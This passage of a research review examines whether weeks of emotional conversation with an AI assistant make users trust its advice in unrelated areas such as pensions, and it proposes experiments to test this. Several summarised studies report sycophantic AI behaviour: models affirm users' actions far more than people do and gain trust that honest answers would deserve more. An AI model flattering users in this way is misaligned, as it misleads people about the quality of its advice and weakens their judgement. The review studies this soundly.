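where c is the share of a change that carries over. Suppose someone expects an assistant to be right about relationships 80% of the time, about health 70% and about pensions 60%. A run of good answers raises her belief about health by 20 points. With c at 0.3, the slope in the three-task experiment's main analysis, the other two rise by 6.

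| Domain | Before | After good experience with health |
|---|---|---|
| Health | 70% | 90% |
| Relationships | 80% | 86% |
| Pensions | 60% | 66% |

This woman's trust in the assistant would depend partly on the domain and partly on her experience in other domains. A survey taken afterwards would show that she trusts it much less on pensions than on health, which might suggest that she judges it domain by domain. But comparing her with someone who had received bad health advice would show that her experience had also affected her view of pensions. Similarly, with the gauges, the faulty aid lost the most trust and the others lost some too.

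The studies are consistent with this account, but none tests all of it. The three-task experiment randomly varied people's experience, but its participants hardly distinguished between the tasks at first. Their starting beliefs, adjusted for the belief they brought with them, differed by less than 3 points between tasks in which the AI's accuracy differed by as much as 60 points. The students using OpenClaw did distinguish between tasks, but they all had the same experiences in the same order. The British trial and the financial study each looked at people in only one domain.

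The value of c is also uncertain. If it is 0.3, a man who comes to see his assistant's marriage advice as 20 points more accurate would expect its pension advice to be 6 points more accurate. If c is about 0.04, as estimated by comparing each person with herself, he would expect an increase of less than 1 point. The value of c may also differ between pairs of domains, since trust in the robots spread mainly to tasks that seemed similar. Biswas and colleagues report one slope for all three tasks, so we can't tell whether beliefs passed more easily between grammar and travel than between grammar and pictures.

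An experiment could settle much of this. Participants would first rate how accurate they expect an assistant to be in six domains. Half would then get good answers in one domain and half would get bad ones, with the correct answers shown. Afterwards, everyone would rate all six domains again and decide, with real money at stake, whether to take the assistant's advice in each. If the two groups differed equally across the five untried domains, people would be adjusting a general opinion of the assistant. If they differed only in the domains most like the one they had tried, similarity would be the better explanation. A third group, given friendly conversation with no right or wrong answers, would show whether comfort can change the same ratings.

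## Does a warm manner make people follow an AI's factual advice?

In some experiments, a warm manner makes people slightly more likely to accept what an AI tells them, while in others it makes no difference or lowers their trust. Agreeing with people seems to raise their trust more reliably than speaking to them kindly. Warm models may be less accurate, so the best-controlled studies give everyone the same information in different tones to isolate how people react to the tone. But every experiment took place in a single session, while the man with the pension question has spent six weeks with his assistant.

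### Agreement with right and wrong answers

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) had 199 people answer six difficult multiple-choice questions with help from a chatbot, such as which South American country has the most plant biodiversity after Brazil. The chatbot gave each person three right answers and three wrong ones. Some participants saw a neutral version, and the rest saw the same answers rewritten with emojis, the opening "Amazing question!" and a friendly offer to explore the topic further. Everyone could search the web or ask another chatbot, and a browser extension recorded which pages they opened.

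The chatbot's warmth did not detectably change whether people checked its answers. But when the chatbot was wrong, the odds that people chose its answer were about twice as high with the warm version. Someone who would have accepted half of the neutral version's wrong answers would accept about two-thirds of the warm version's. If warmth had no effect, a difference at least this large would arise about 3% of the time.

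The paper presents this as evidence that warmth increases overreliance, but warmth had almost the same effect on right answers, raising the odds of acceptance by a factor of 1.9. One result just passed the usual threshold for statistical significance and the other just missed it, so that difference means little. A simpler reading is that warmth made people slightly more likely to accept whatever the chatbot told them. Whether that helps or harms someone would depend on how often their assistant is right.

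Even this reading is uncertain. Across right and wrong answers together, the odds of agreement were 1.6 times as high with the warm version, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 8% of the time. The analysis also adjusted for people's trust in chatbots and for how hard they thought each question was for the chatbot. People reported both after interacting with the chatbot, so if its warmth had changed those opinions, the adjustment would have hidden or distorted part of the effect of warmth.

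Warmth had no detectable effect on how many questions people got right. Its effects when the chatbot was right and when it was wrong would partly cancel out. Each question also had four options, so a person who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still choose another wrong one.

### Decisions about a flood barrier

In *Personalized to Persuade*, the same researchers (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) also tested whether warmth changes a decision. They asked 407 people in the UK to imagine a city facing worsening floods. Experts recommended setting money aside for the risks of a new flood barrier, which would leave less for other public services. Participants decided whether to approve this budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. They then talked to an AI assistant that argued the experts had exaggerated the risks, and made both judgements again.

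The assistant gave everyone the same counterarguments, but its manner varied in two ways. Its tone was either neutral or warm, with praise and emojis, and its explanations were either plain or tailored to the participant's work, studies or hobbies.

The assistant influenced people's decisions in every version. Between 54% and 60% of those who first approved the budget later rejected it, while only 9.5% of those who first rejected it later approved it. Neither warmth nor tailoring had a detectable effect on these decisions.

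The plain, neutral assistant lowered people's confidence in the experts the most. Adding either warmth or tailoring alone made the drop about 7 points smaller. Adding both made it only 3.6 points smaller, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Someone looking only at confidence might conclude that warmth backfires, but the study found no effect on people's decisions.

People who rated the assistant as more competent were more likely to turn against the budget, but feeling emotionally secure with it did not predict this change. This suggests that cognitive trust matters more to decisions than affective trust. The evidence is weak because participants rated their trust after deciding and may have adjusted their ratings to fit their decisions.

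The city was imaginary, so there was no right answer and participants had nothing to lose. The experiment shows that an assistant can change people's minds without warmth, but not that they were wrong to listen. People might think harder about advice on moving their own pensions.

### Warmth compared with competence

Warmth had a clearer effect on trust when researchers compared a wider range of manners. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) recruited 115 people, mostly young adults in Los Angeles. Each talked with a chatbot about either biology, American history, a healthy lifestyle or relationships.

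The researchers instructed the chatbot to show minimal, medium or maximal amounts of two qualities. For 58 participants, these were warmth and competence. For the other 57, they were cognitive empathy (understanding what someone feels) and affective empathy (sharing the feeling). Each person exchanged two messages with each of the nine combinations, which produced more than 2,000 exchanges in total. The table shows the change in trust on a seven-point scale.

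| Quality | From minimal to medium | From minimal to maximal |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | +1.97 | +2.31 |
| Warmth | +0.54 | +0.60 |
| Cognitive empathy | +0.53 | +0.50 |
| Affective empathy | No detectable change | No detectable change |

Competence affected trust about four times as much as warmth did. That ratio depends on how the researchers defined each level, because a chatbot told to be barely competent may give answers that anyone would distrust, while one told to be barely warm may only be curt. Nearly all the gain in trust from warmth came between the minimal and medium levels, so it seems that a cold manner reduces trust but that being more than ordinarily friendly adds little.

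Warmth also raised people's ratings of the chatbot's competence by about 0.4 points, a small halo effect. Cognitive empathy raised these ratings by about 0.8 points, but affective empathy did not raise them detectably. People may reasonably take an understanding of their feelings as a sign of intelligence. If so, an assistant that follows the details of a user's divorce may seem more competent on other subjects than one that only says it feels sad.

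People who discussed personal topics felt closer to the chatbot than those who discussed factual ones, at least in the half of the experiment on warmth and competence, but they didn't trust it detectably more. Like the comparison of Replika and ChatGPT users, this is mild evidence against the idea that closeness alone produces trust. The result doesn't show that people trust one assistant equally across domains, because each participant discussed only one topic. Each half also had fewer than 60 people, so the researchers could have missed a moderate difference.

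### A financial adviser called David

The experiment closest in subject to the pension case found no direct effect of a human-like manner on trust. In *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, Reani, He and Bao (2026) had 1,256 people, most of them in the United States, ask an AI financial adviser how to invest their savings. They independently varied the adviser's picture (a man's photograph or a picture of a computer), name (David or a code number) and conversational style (friendly or procedural).

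None of these features, alone or in combination, detectably changed cognitive or affective trust. But people who saw the adviser as more human-like trusted it more. Each extra point of perceived human-likeness, on a seven-point scale, was associated with 0.22 points more cognitive trust and 0.40 points more affective trust. The paper concludes that human-likeness increases trust, which lowers the perceived risk of following the advice, but this conclusion is based on correlations. Trusting an adviser could also make it seem more human, or some people could give high ratings to everything.

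The features may also have been too weak to test the idea. The friendly style raised perceived human-likeness by only 0.29 points. Even if each point of human-likeness caused a 0.22-point rise in cognitive trust, the friendly style would raise trust by just 0.06 points on a seven-point scale, too little for an experiment of this size to detect reliably. The result therefore rules out a large effect of a friendly style in one conversation. It is much weaker evidence about people who, after weeks of talking, have come to think of their assistant almost as a person.

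Perceived human-likeness was less strongly linked to trust among people who said they knew more about finance. By the paper's estimates, each additional point of perceived human-likeness was associated with about 0.25 more points of cognitive trust among people with little knowledge and 0.17 among people with a lot. This fits the earlier argument that people rely more on an adviser's manner when they can't judge the advice, although some participants may have overestimated their knowledge.

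Another experiment with an AI financial adviser, by Takayanagi and colleagues, had a contrasting result. Users trusted an extroverted adviser more even though its guidance was worse, according to Yazan and colleagues, who cite the experiment in their search study.

### Being told you are right

Kindness and agreement often come together, so people may confuse their effects. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) separated the two in one of the three experiments in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*. The three experiments had 2,405 American participants in total.

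In the first two experiments, participants imagined themselves in a dispute from Reddit, an online forum whose users had judged the person asking for advice to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either affirmed what the person had done or disapproved of it. In the third, 800 people spent eight rounds discussing a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot that took one side or the other. According to the study's preprint, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the researchers asked for fairly minor quarrels in which blame was open to dispute.

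Participants who talked to the affirming chatbot were about 25% more convinced that they had been right and about 10% less willing to make amends. They also trusted it more, rating its capability 0.43 points higher and its integrity 0.45 points higher on seven-point scales. Across the first and third experiments, affirmation raised these two kinds of trust by 6% to 9%.

Participants rated the chatbot after hearing its advice about a quarrel, and those who agreed with the advice had an ordinary reason to think the chatbot capable. Their ratings therefore don't establish that flattery made it seem more capable in general. Nobody asked participants whether they would follow its advice on another subject.

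The experiments also had no neutral reply because, as Cheng and colleagues explain, people often took replies meant to be neutral as approval. The difference could therefore come partly from disapproval lowering trust. Either way, a user in the pension case may trust a flattering assistant more than an honest one, even when the honest one deserves more trust.

The first experiment, with 804 people, varied tone separately from affirmation by giving some replies a warm, human-like style and others a neutral, machine-like one. Tone had no overall effect on trust, on the perceived quality of the reply or on how right people felt. But tone and affirmation may interact. Affirmation raised trust in the AI's integrity by 0.57 points less when the reply was warm than when it was neutral. This also means warmth helped this trust more when the reply was critical, perhaps because kindness makes criticism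 seem fair. The result only just reached significance, so it needs repeating.

In practice, assistants that comfort people probably also agree with them often. Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading AI models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. If the man trusts the assistant more after weeks of conversation, the cause might be that it keeps taking his side. He might not notice this, since participants often described the affirming chatbots as fair or objective.

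Stated trust was also a poor guide to how much a reply influenced people. In the second experiment, 801 participants read replies labeled as written by either a person or an AI. They rated the AI 0.56 points less capable, but affirming replies changed their view of the dispute about as much under either label. People who say they doubt their assistant may therefore be influenced by it just as much.

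### Judging someone else's companion

For *COMPANIONSIM*, Anthis, Díaz and Shelby (2026) used an AI model to write 2,240 conversations between a user and a chatbot. Most contained one of 13 companion-like behaviours, such as validating the user's feelings, describing a personal history or claiming a romantic bond with the user. Others contained no deliberate companion-like behaviour, criticism of the user, or a reminder that the chatbot was an AI. Participants read the transcripts and rated how much they would trust the chatbot. However, people who read someone else's conversation may dislike behaviour that the user enjoys.

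Among 628 American raters, a chatbot's companion-like behaviour slightly lowered cognitive trust (coefficient −0.13). A second study of 3,646 people in the United States, Britain, India and Nigeria found an even smaller drop (−0.04). In the first study, frequent use of AI had a coefficient of +0.51, so the raters' own habits seem to have mattered more than the chatbot's behaviour. The drop in that study was clear among women and the older half of the sample, but men and younger people showed no significant change.

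Claims of a relationship, such as calling the user "my darling" while answering a question, lowered every rating in both studies. Validation alone lowered cognitive trust in the American study but did not significantly lower the other ratings. The comparison was imperfect because an automated check found validation in 57% of the conversations that the researchers had not designed to include it.

Reminders that the chatbot was an AI also lowered cognitive trust among the American raters. So a disclaimer can make people more cautious, at least when they read it in someone else's conversation. The study did not vary whether the chatbot's answers were right, so it can't show whether disclaimers help people match their trust to the accuracy of the answers or simply lower trust in all answers.

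One result from the second study fits spillover better. Raters placed more cognitive trust in chatbots in conversations where users expressed emotions or shared their background. But the chatbots had different tasks in those conversations and may have made fewer factual claims that raters could doubt.

### Why do the results differ?

In the search study, Yazan and colleagues suggest uncertainty as a possible cause: people who find conflicting answers may be swayed by a warm tone. If so, warmth should have had more effect when the chatbot was wrong, because its answer would then have conflicted with other sources more often. But warmth had nearly the same effect when the chatbot was right. The budget experiment also doesn't fit this explanation well, since warmth didn't change people's decisions even though nobody knew anything about the imaginary city. In that paper, Yazan and colleagues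 reply that uncertainty may not have bothered people because a mistake would have had no consequences for them. That is reasonable, but neither experiment varied uncertainty or the stakes.

Companion-like behaviour may have done badly in CompanionSim because people read transcripts instead of taking part. An endearment may look manipulative to a reader but comfort the person it is addressed to. But taking part isn't enough to make warmth work, because it didn't work in the financial and budget experiments, where people talked directly to the assistants. Affirmation, by contrast, raised trust in the AI's capability by similar amounts when people read about an imagined dispute (0.47 points) and when they discussed their own (0.43 points).

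The budget result is harder to interpret because the replies also differed in length and readability. Tailored replies were about 21 words longer than the others, and both warmth and tailoring made replies easier to read. When the researchers adjusted for length and readability, the separate effects of warmth and tailoring on confidence were no longer significant. This doesn't prove that length or readability caused those effects, since both changed along with the assistant's manner. Length also can't explain why tailoring made only the neutral assistant less persuasive, since tailoring added the same number of words to the warm assistant's replies.

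A chatbot may also be too warm. Emojis can look unprofessional in advice about a public budget, and the neutral assistant may have seemed cold but competent, as the colder groups did in the experiments on how people judge one another. But in the search study, only seven of the 199 participants mentioned the chatbot's warmth when explaining how they decided whether to trust it; four said it put them off and three said it helped. Kadambi and colleagues suggest that friendliness without competence can seem superficial, but they found no sign that the effect of warmth on trust depended on how competent the chatbot was. There is better evidence that extra warmth stops helping than that it does harm, except when a chatbot claims a relationship with the user.

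A better explanation may be that many of the "neutral" assistants were already fairly warm. Participants rated their warmth above the midpoint of seven-point scales, at 4.78 in the search study and 4.49 in the budget experiment. These experiments therefore compared fairly warm assistants with warmer ones, whereas Kadambi and colleagues included a chatbot with as little warmth as possible. Their participants also tried nine versions each, which made the differences easy to notice. People in most of the other experiments used only one version, so they had no colder one to compare it with, and neither does someone who uses a single assistant every evening.

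### Warmth and advice in the same conversation

Unlike the pension case, most of these experiments varied warmth in the same conversation that contained the advice. When participants accepted more answers from the warm search chatbot, they might have trusted it more, or the enthusiastic wording might have made the answers themselves more convincing. Only the greater trust would be spillover, because the effect of the wording would disappear if the assistant comforted someone on Monday and gave him plain financial advice on Tuesday.

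Over several weeks, a person may tell an assistant things he has told nobody else, see it recall them and come to expect its help. A warm tone or a few emojis in a single session can't create that history, so the experiments that found no effect of warmth are only weak evidence that a relationship has none. The experiments that did find an effect show that an assistant's manner or agreement can influence people who have just met it, but they don't show whether that influence lasts until the next conversation or carries over to a different subject.

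## What do weeks of emotional conversation do to reliance on an AI?

In a month-long British trial, people who talked to an AI about their feelings said they relied on it more than did people who debated politics with it. The extra reliance was probably mostly for help with the subjects they had discussed. Nobody seems to have published an experiment testing whether weeks of emotional conversation make people more likely to follow the same AI's advice about something unrelated, such as a pension.

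### A month of talking about feelings or politics

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,028 UK adults, of whom 1,996 had at least one conversation and 1,820 stayed until the end. Every weekday for four weeks, participants talked for five to ten minutes with a version of Llama-3.1-70B, an open-weight language model. Half were randomly assigned to discuss emotional and personal matters, choosing from 25 topics about health, careers and relationships. The other half debated UK policies with the AI, which always argued for them.

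The researchers also randomly varied whether the AI remembered earlier conversations and how hard it tried to form a relationship. They controlled the second with a steering vector, a pattern they added to or subtracted from the model's internal activity while it wrote. Adding it made the model joke, describe feelings and experiences it claimed to have, and show a personal interest in the user, while subtracting it made the model cold and formal. Users can often override a personality set by written instructions by asking the AI to behave differently, but they couldn't easily override the steering vector this way.

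Participants rated each conversation and, every Friday, their attachment to the AI. The table shows the differences in points on scales from 0 to 100.

| Rating | Relationship-seeking AI compared with relationship-avoiding AI | Emotional conversation compared with political |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance on the AI | +2.7 | +8.6 |
| Helpfulness | +0.2 (could be chance) | −4.3 |
| Likeability | +5.4 | +2.1 |
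| How engaging it was | +7.4 | +0.6 (could be chance) |
| Feeling understood | +10.3 | +3.5 |
| Comfort with sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 | +6.7 |

The gap in reliance between the emotional and political groups grew from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the fourth.

### What the reliance questions asked

Kirk and colleagues scored reliance by averaging participants' agreement with two statements, because people who agreed with one tended to agree with the other. The first was that they had used information from the AI or acted on its advice that week, and the second was that they wished they could talk to it about "problems or decisions" between sessions. The average doesn't show how much of the rise came from acting on advice and how much from wanting to talk.

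Emotional conversation also gives people more advice they can use. Someone who has discussed their insomnia can try going to bed at a fixed time, but someone who has debated a new tax has little to act on that week. This difference would produce a gap even if both groups trusted the AI equally. The gap would also appear early, and almost three-quarters of the final gap was present after the first week. The later growth of 2.9 points fits a slow increase in trust better, though some advice takes several weeks to follow.

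Neither statement mentioned a subject the participant hadn't discussed. A participant who wanted to talk about "problems or decisions" might have had money in mind, but after a month of conversations about relationships she was probably thinking of relationships. The statements also didn't cover whether the advice was right. The result is good evidence that emotional conversation increases reported reliance compared with political debate, but it can't show that people would rely on the AI in another domain or accept its mistakes there.

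### Liked more, but not rated more helpful

Participants liked the relationship-seeking versions of the AI 5.4 points more but rated them only 0.2 points more helpful on a 100-point scale. The margin of error for the helpfulness difference ran from −1.9 to 2.3, so a simple halo effect, in which liking an AI makes it seem more helpful, is unlikely to exceed about two points.

This counts against the strong form of the halo effect, since participants had just had the conversation they were rating. It is less informative about the weaker form, which concerns qualities people haven't seen, such as the assistant's skill with pensions.

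Reliance still rose by 2.7 points with the relationship-seeking versions. People may therefore rely more on an AI they feel close to without thinking it more useful, which is one of the two ways trust could spill over. The evidence for this is weak, because the rise only just reached statistical significance and wishing to talk to the AI between sessions may be a sign of enjoying its company.

The steering made the model more sycophantic as well as friendlier. When Kirk and colleagues tested it over a slightly wider range of settings than they used in the trial, its sycophancy score rose from 37% at the coldest setting to 89% at the most relationship-seeking. Some of the effect on reliance may have come from the model agreeing with people more.

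### Three weeks of agreement

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 US adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no AI. Those with an AI had twelve conversations with it over three weeks about personal matters such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers instructed all three versions to use the same tone, so the study separates the effects of agreement from those of friendliness better than the British trial does.

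People who used the sycophantic version reported stronger intentions to act on its advice than those who used the other versions. They still preferred to seek personal advice from friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale than in the neutral group. The difference appeared early and lasted for all three weeks. Intentions to act on the advice didn't grow over time, so repeated conversations showed little sign of building up reliance. Only ratings of how well people felt the AI understood them rose from session to session.

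In a separate experiment with 391 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that one conversation with a sycophantic AI made people feel more supported and valued than one with a neutral AI. People did not rate its information and practical advice detectably higher. Another 500 people tried all three versions of the AI, and 55% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than those who chose another version to say that theirs gave the most useful advice.

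People therefore seem able to tell comfort from good information when a researcher asks about each, although participants in the three-week trial rated the sycophantic conversations as more helpful overall. They may not use that distinction when deciding what to do. The researchers asked whether participants intended to act on personal advice, so the trial doesn't show whether someone whose AI had always taken his side would also follow its advice about money.

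### A trial that seems to disagree

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that personal conversation slightly lowered emotional dependence on an AI. In this trial by MIT and OpenAI, 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them personal topics (such as what they were grateful for), non-personal topics (such as how history had shaped technology) or a free choice. They also varied whether people typed or spoke.

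After a month, the personal group scored 0.06 points lower on emotional dependence than the free-choice group, on a scale from 1 to 5. This contradicts the British trial less than it seems to, because emotional dependence here meant needing the chatbot and feeling distress without it, while the British reliance score measured using its advice and wanting to discuss problems with it. A person can act on an assistant's advice every week without missing it when it is unavailable. The free-choice group could also talk about personal matters, so the study did not compare emotional conversation with practical conversation.

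The 0.06-point difference also comes from comparing people who spent equal time with the chatbot. People free to choose their topics talked for about 6.0 minutes a day, and those with personal topics talked for 5.1. If the topics caused that gap in time, holding time constant removes part of their effect. Among people who talked for longer each day, the personal and free-choice groups no longer differed detectably in dependence.

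Fang and colleagues measured trust only at the end, and found that people who trusted the chatbot more were also more dependent on it. Trust may have led to dependence, or the reverse. Comparing final trust between the randomly assigned groups would better show whether personal conversation builds trust.

### From everyday tasks to confiding

Many people seem to start having emotional conversations with AI while using it for ordinary tasks. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang et al., 2026) gives the example of a worker who asks for help with a tense email and ends up complaining about the colleague who will receive it. If the AI replies kindly, she may return when she is upset about something else. The paper cites an analysis of a Reddit community for people with AI companions, many of whom were not looking for one when they began.

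This is another reason people who confide in an AI might also trust its financial advice. Some of them may have begun with financial questions, liked the answers and only later started to confide.

Shi and colleagues also report new figures from the MIT and OpenAI trial. Participants said at the start and end whether they would rather discuss personal issues with a human or an AI. In the personal group, preference for AI rose by 11.6% and preference for humans fell by 10.3%. The free-choice group showed a 9.5% rise and a 5.4% fall, and the changes in the non-personal group were negligible.

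The last result is mild evidence against trust carrying over from practical subjects to emotional ones. A month of discussing history and technology did not make people want to confide in ChatGPT. In the email example, the turning point would then be when the task becomes personal. Trust could behave differently in the opposite direction, from confiding to practical advice, which the question about personal issues didn't test.

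In Britain, people tend to trust AI least on the subject closest to companionship. Enock and Margetts (2026) surveyed 2,002 adults in December 2025 for *Large Language Models in the UK*. Between 63% and 70% at least somewhat trusted AI chatbots on health, legal matters, elections, climate change and public services, but only 38% did on personal relationships. Among people who used chatbots at least weekly, 31% used them for personal and emotional support. If the man with the pension question is typical, he may have trusted his assistant on practical matters before he trusted it about his marriage. His trust in its pension advice would then have less room to grow over weeks of comforting conversation.

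### What companion users and teenagers say

Some people give an AI a good deal of authority in their conversations with companion chatbots. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 114 conversations that 110 adults had donated from Replika and Character.AI, a service on which people talk to AI characters. They looked for behaviours that might signal emotional overreliance, which they define as reliance that becomes compulsive or exclusive or reduces a person's autonomy. They found at least one such behaviour in 63% of the conversations, but fewer than 10% of users' messages contained any.

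Two of these behaviours concern advice. Some users treated the companion's judgement as reliable after it had supported them, and some let it interpret their feelings and relationships. One user told the companion that it would be to blame if a break-up went badly. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026) describes a related problem among people in romantic relationships with AI. One participant sometimes found it hard to tell the right answer from the one they wanted to hear.

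These users deferred to their companions about love, guilt and family, the same subjects on which the companions had comforted them. The transcripts can't show whether users followed the advice. At least half of the 63 donors whose files had usable dates had histories covering less than a day, so the collection provides little evidence of how trust develops over weeks.

Trust can also be high with hardly any companionship. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Teenagers' Trust in AI Chatbots*, surveyed 152 school students in Shanghai and interviewed 15 of them. The students used chatbots mostly for schoolwork and based their trust on how useful the answers were. One said that if she was unsure of a multiple-choice answer and the chatbot chose another, she would "definitely believe it". Another said that her trust came from having something that responded when she needed help, not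 from "how long it has accompanied me" or from emotional value.

The interviews show that people can trust an AI's answers without confiding in it. But few of these students confided in a chatbot, so the interviews are a weak test of whether confiding adds to that trust. People may also be wrong about where their trust comes from, just as students in the 1977 halo experiment were wrong about what influenced their judgments.

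### Who seems most affected?

In the MIT and OpenAI trial, heavy users, people who had used companion apps before, and older people ended with more emotional dependence than other participants, even after the analysis allowed for how dependent they had been early on. The man with the pension question is 58 and talks to his assistant most evenings, so he fits two of these descriptions. But the researchers did not control who used the chatbot heavily, and they describe these results as exploratory. Loneliness, for example, could lead someone both to talk for longer and to become dependent.

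The trial of sycophantic AI suggests a broader risk. Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether the AI's effects were stronger among people with weaker social ties, more agreeable personalities or more prior trust in AI advice, and found no difference. This is better evidence about who is susceptible because it compares the effect of a randomly assigned AI across different kinds of people. A heavy user may end a trial with a high score even if the trial changed her no more than anyone else.

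In the British trial, 23% of participants came to feel sadder about their conversations ending while liking the AI less. Kirk and colleagues estimate that combining a relationship-seeking AI with emotional conversation produced one additional such person for every 11 people who had both. Among the Shanghai students, boys trusted chatbots more than girls did, and from about age 16 and a half, students with more social anxiety trusted them less. These findings are about dependence, personal advice or general trust, so they suggest whom to study for trust that carries over to unrelated domains but don't show who is prone to it.

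### The experiment that would answer the question

The closest existing experiment is *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) in which 992 people discussed relationships with an AI for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. Participants then did an unrelated task, thinking of new uses for a household item while the AI made some impossible suggestions. They believed that part of their bonus depended on giving plausible answers, so accepting the impossible suggestions could cost them money.

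The researchers randomly varied how much the AI knew about each person, but everyone talked about relationships. A difference between groups in the final task could therefore show an effect of personalisation, but not of emotional conversation. A group that discussed practical matters for the same five days would have brought the study much closer to testing spillover.

A full test could work as follows.

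1. Researchers randomly assign people to four weeks of emotional or practical conversation with the same assistant. The sessions are equally long and the assistant is equally polite. The practical topics, such as cooking and travel, leave out money.
2. A few days after the last session, each person answers twenty questions about an imaginary saver, such as which of two pensions will be worth more after fees. Every question has a right answer.
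3. Each person first answers alone, then sees advice and gives a final answer. The advice is wrong on ten of the questions. For half of each group it comes from the familiar assistant, and for the other half from a new one with a different name that gives the same advice in the same words.
4. Each correct final answer earns money, and nobody learns the answers until the end.

Suppose people followed wrong advice at these rates.

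| | Familiar assistant | New assistant |
|---|---|---|
| After emotional conversation | 57% | 52% |
| After practical conversation | 50% | 50% |

Emotional conversation raised reliance on the familiar assistant by 7 points and on the new one by 2. A good mood should make people more receptive to both assistants, so the 2 points may be mood. The remainder is

spillover = (57 − 50) − (52 − 50) = 5 percentage points

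This subtraction could remove too much. If a month of comfort made people trust every AI more, they would trust the new assistant more too, and the subtraction would remove that effect. The bank leaflet suggested earlier would help to separate this explanation from mood, because greater trust in AI should not make the leaflet more persuasive.

The practical group is there because people may come to trust an assistant simply by using it. Akbulut and colleagues found that repeated use changed how competent, useful and close the AI seemed more than personalisation did. The practical conversations would have to be as engaging as the emotional ones. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a 21-day trial in which 183 people either talked to an AI companion or played word games every day, and the word games were more habit-forming. Without the word-game group,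 the researchers might have blamed companionship for a habit that any enjoyable daily activity could create.

Practical conversation may also build trust if the assistant gives good recipes and travel tips. Equal reliance in the two groups could therefore mean that neither kind of conversation affected reliance, or that both affected it equally. A third group that did not talk to an AI during the month would help distinguish these possibilities.

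The final task should also be new to everyone. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan et al., 2026) found that people preferred an AI adviser whose reasons matched their values, but less strongly when they considered using the same advisers for other tasks. Those choices were hypothetical and didn't follow an emotional conversation, but they show why researchers can't assume that people who like an adviser in one setting will choose it in another.

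### Why measure what people do?

Asking people how much they trust the assistant would be cheaper, but it could give the wrong answer. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants decided how to split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity, knowing that the researchers would carry out the winner's decision. Some first discussed it with ChatGPT, some with another participant and some with nobody. The study included 572 people, counting those who gave advice.

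People rated the AI as far more trustworthy than the human advisers, by 0.92 standard deviations, and its advice as more convincing. Yet the average donation was £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice. These differences in donations could easily be due to chance. From the ratings alone, one might have concluded that the AI had much more influence.

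The experiment doesn't prove that trust has no effect on behaviour. When advisers suggested an amount, the AI suggested £36.70 on average and the humans £35.90, so people who closely followed either would have donated about the same amount. The groups were also so small that the experiment could have missed a difference of a few pounds. In the pension experiment, wrong advice would always point to a different answer from the right one, so it would be easy to see when people followed it. Recording people's first answers would also show who changed their minds and who had already made the same mistake.

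### How many people would it take?

A small trial would probably miss a realistic effect. Suppose that people follow wrong advice 50% of the time after practical conversation and 55% after emotional conversation, and that each person makes one decision. The usual formula for comparing two percentages is

people per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is 0.50 and p₂ is 0.55. The value 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. The formula gives 7.84 × 0.4975 ÷ 0.0025, or about 1,560 people per group. The British trial had about 1,000 people in each of its emotional and political groups, so with one decision per person it would have had only about a 60% chance of detecting a 5-point rise.

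Separating spillover from mood requires more participants, because the researcher has to compare two differences, each with its own random error. The table assumes the same 80% chance of detection.

| What the experiment compares | People per group | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional and practical conversation, familiar assistant only | 1,560 | 3,100 |
| The same, with a new assistant added, if spillover is 5 points | 3,100 | 12,500 |
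| The same, if spillover is 2.5 points | 12,500 | 50,000 |

Asking each person to make several decisions would reduce the number of participants needed. Ten decisions by one person provide less information than one decision by each of ten people, because someone who follows wrong advice once is more likely to do so again. If the correlation between one person's decisions is 0.2, giving each person ten pieces of wrong advice would cut the 12,500 to about 3,500, less than twice the size of the British trial. If about a tenth of participants dropped out, as in that trial, the researchers would need to recruit about 3,900.

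## Can product design restore domain-by-domain trust?

Product design can change whether experience with one part of a system affects trust in the rest. But the best experiment on this, which used voice assistants in a simulated smart home, doesn't show that this made people's trust more accurate. Participants also didn't confide in the assistants. Nobody seems to have published an experiment on whether a separate persona, a separate memory or a plainer tone helps users of an AI assistant judge its advice domain by domain.

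### One voice or four

Lopez and colleagues wanted to prevent system-wide trust, in which a fault in one part of a system changes users' trust in every part. They had 82 students use a mock phone app to set the lights in four rooms. For each room, students could move a slider themselves or hand the job to a voice assistant, which then reported whether it had succeeded. Half the students had one assistant for the whole house, and the other half had four, each with its own name, voice and room.

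All four controls worked perfectly for the first 12 trials. In the next 48, the living-room control worked 60% of the time, while the other three still worked perfectly. Students rated their trust in each room's control from 0 to 100 after each stage.

| | One voice, before the fault | One voice, after | Four voices, before the fault | Four voices, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the living room | 47 | 21 | 45 | 24 |
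| Trust in the other rooms (average) | 46 | 65 | 45 | 42 |
| How often students used the assistant in the living room | 35% | 28% | 35% | 22% |
| How often they used it in the other rooms (average) | 34% | 51% | 36% | 35% |

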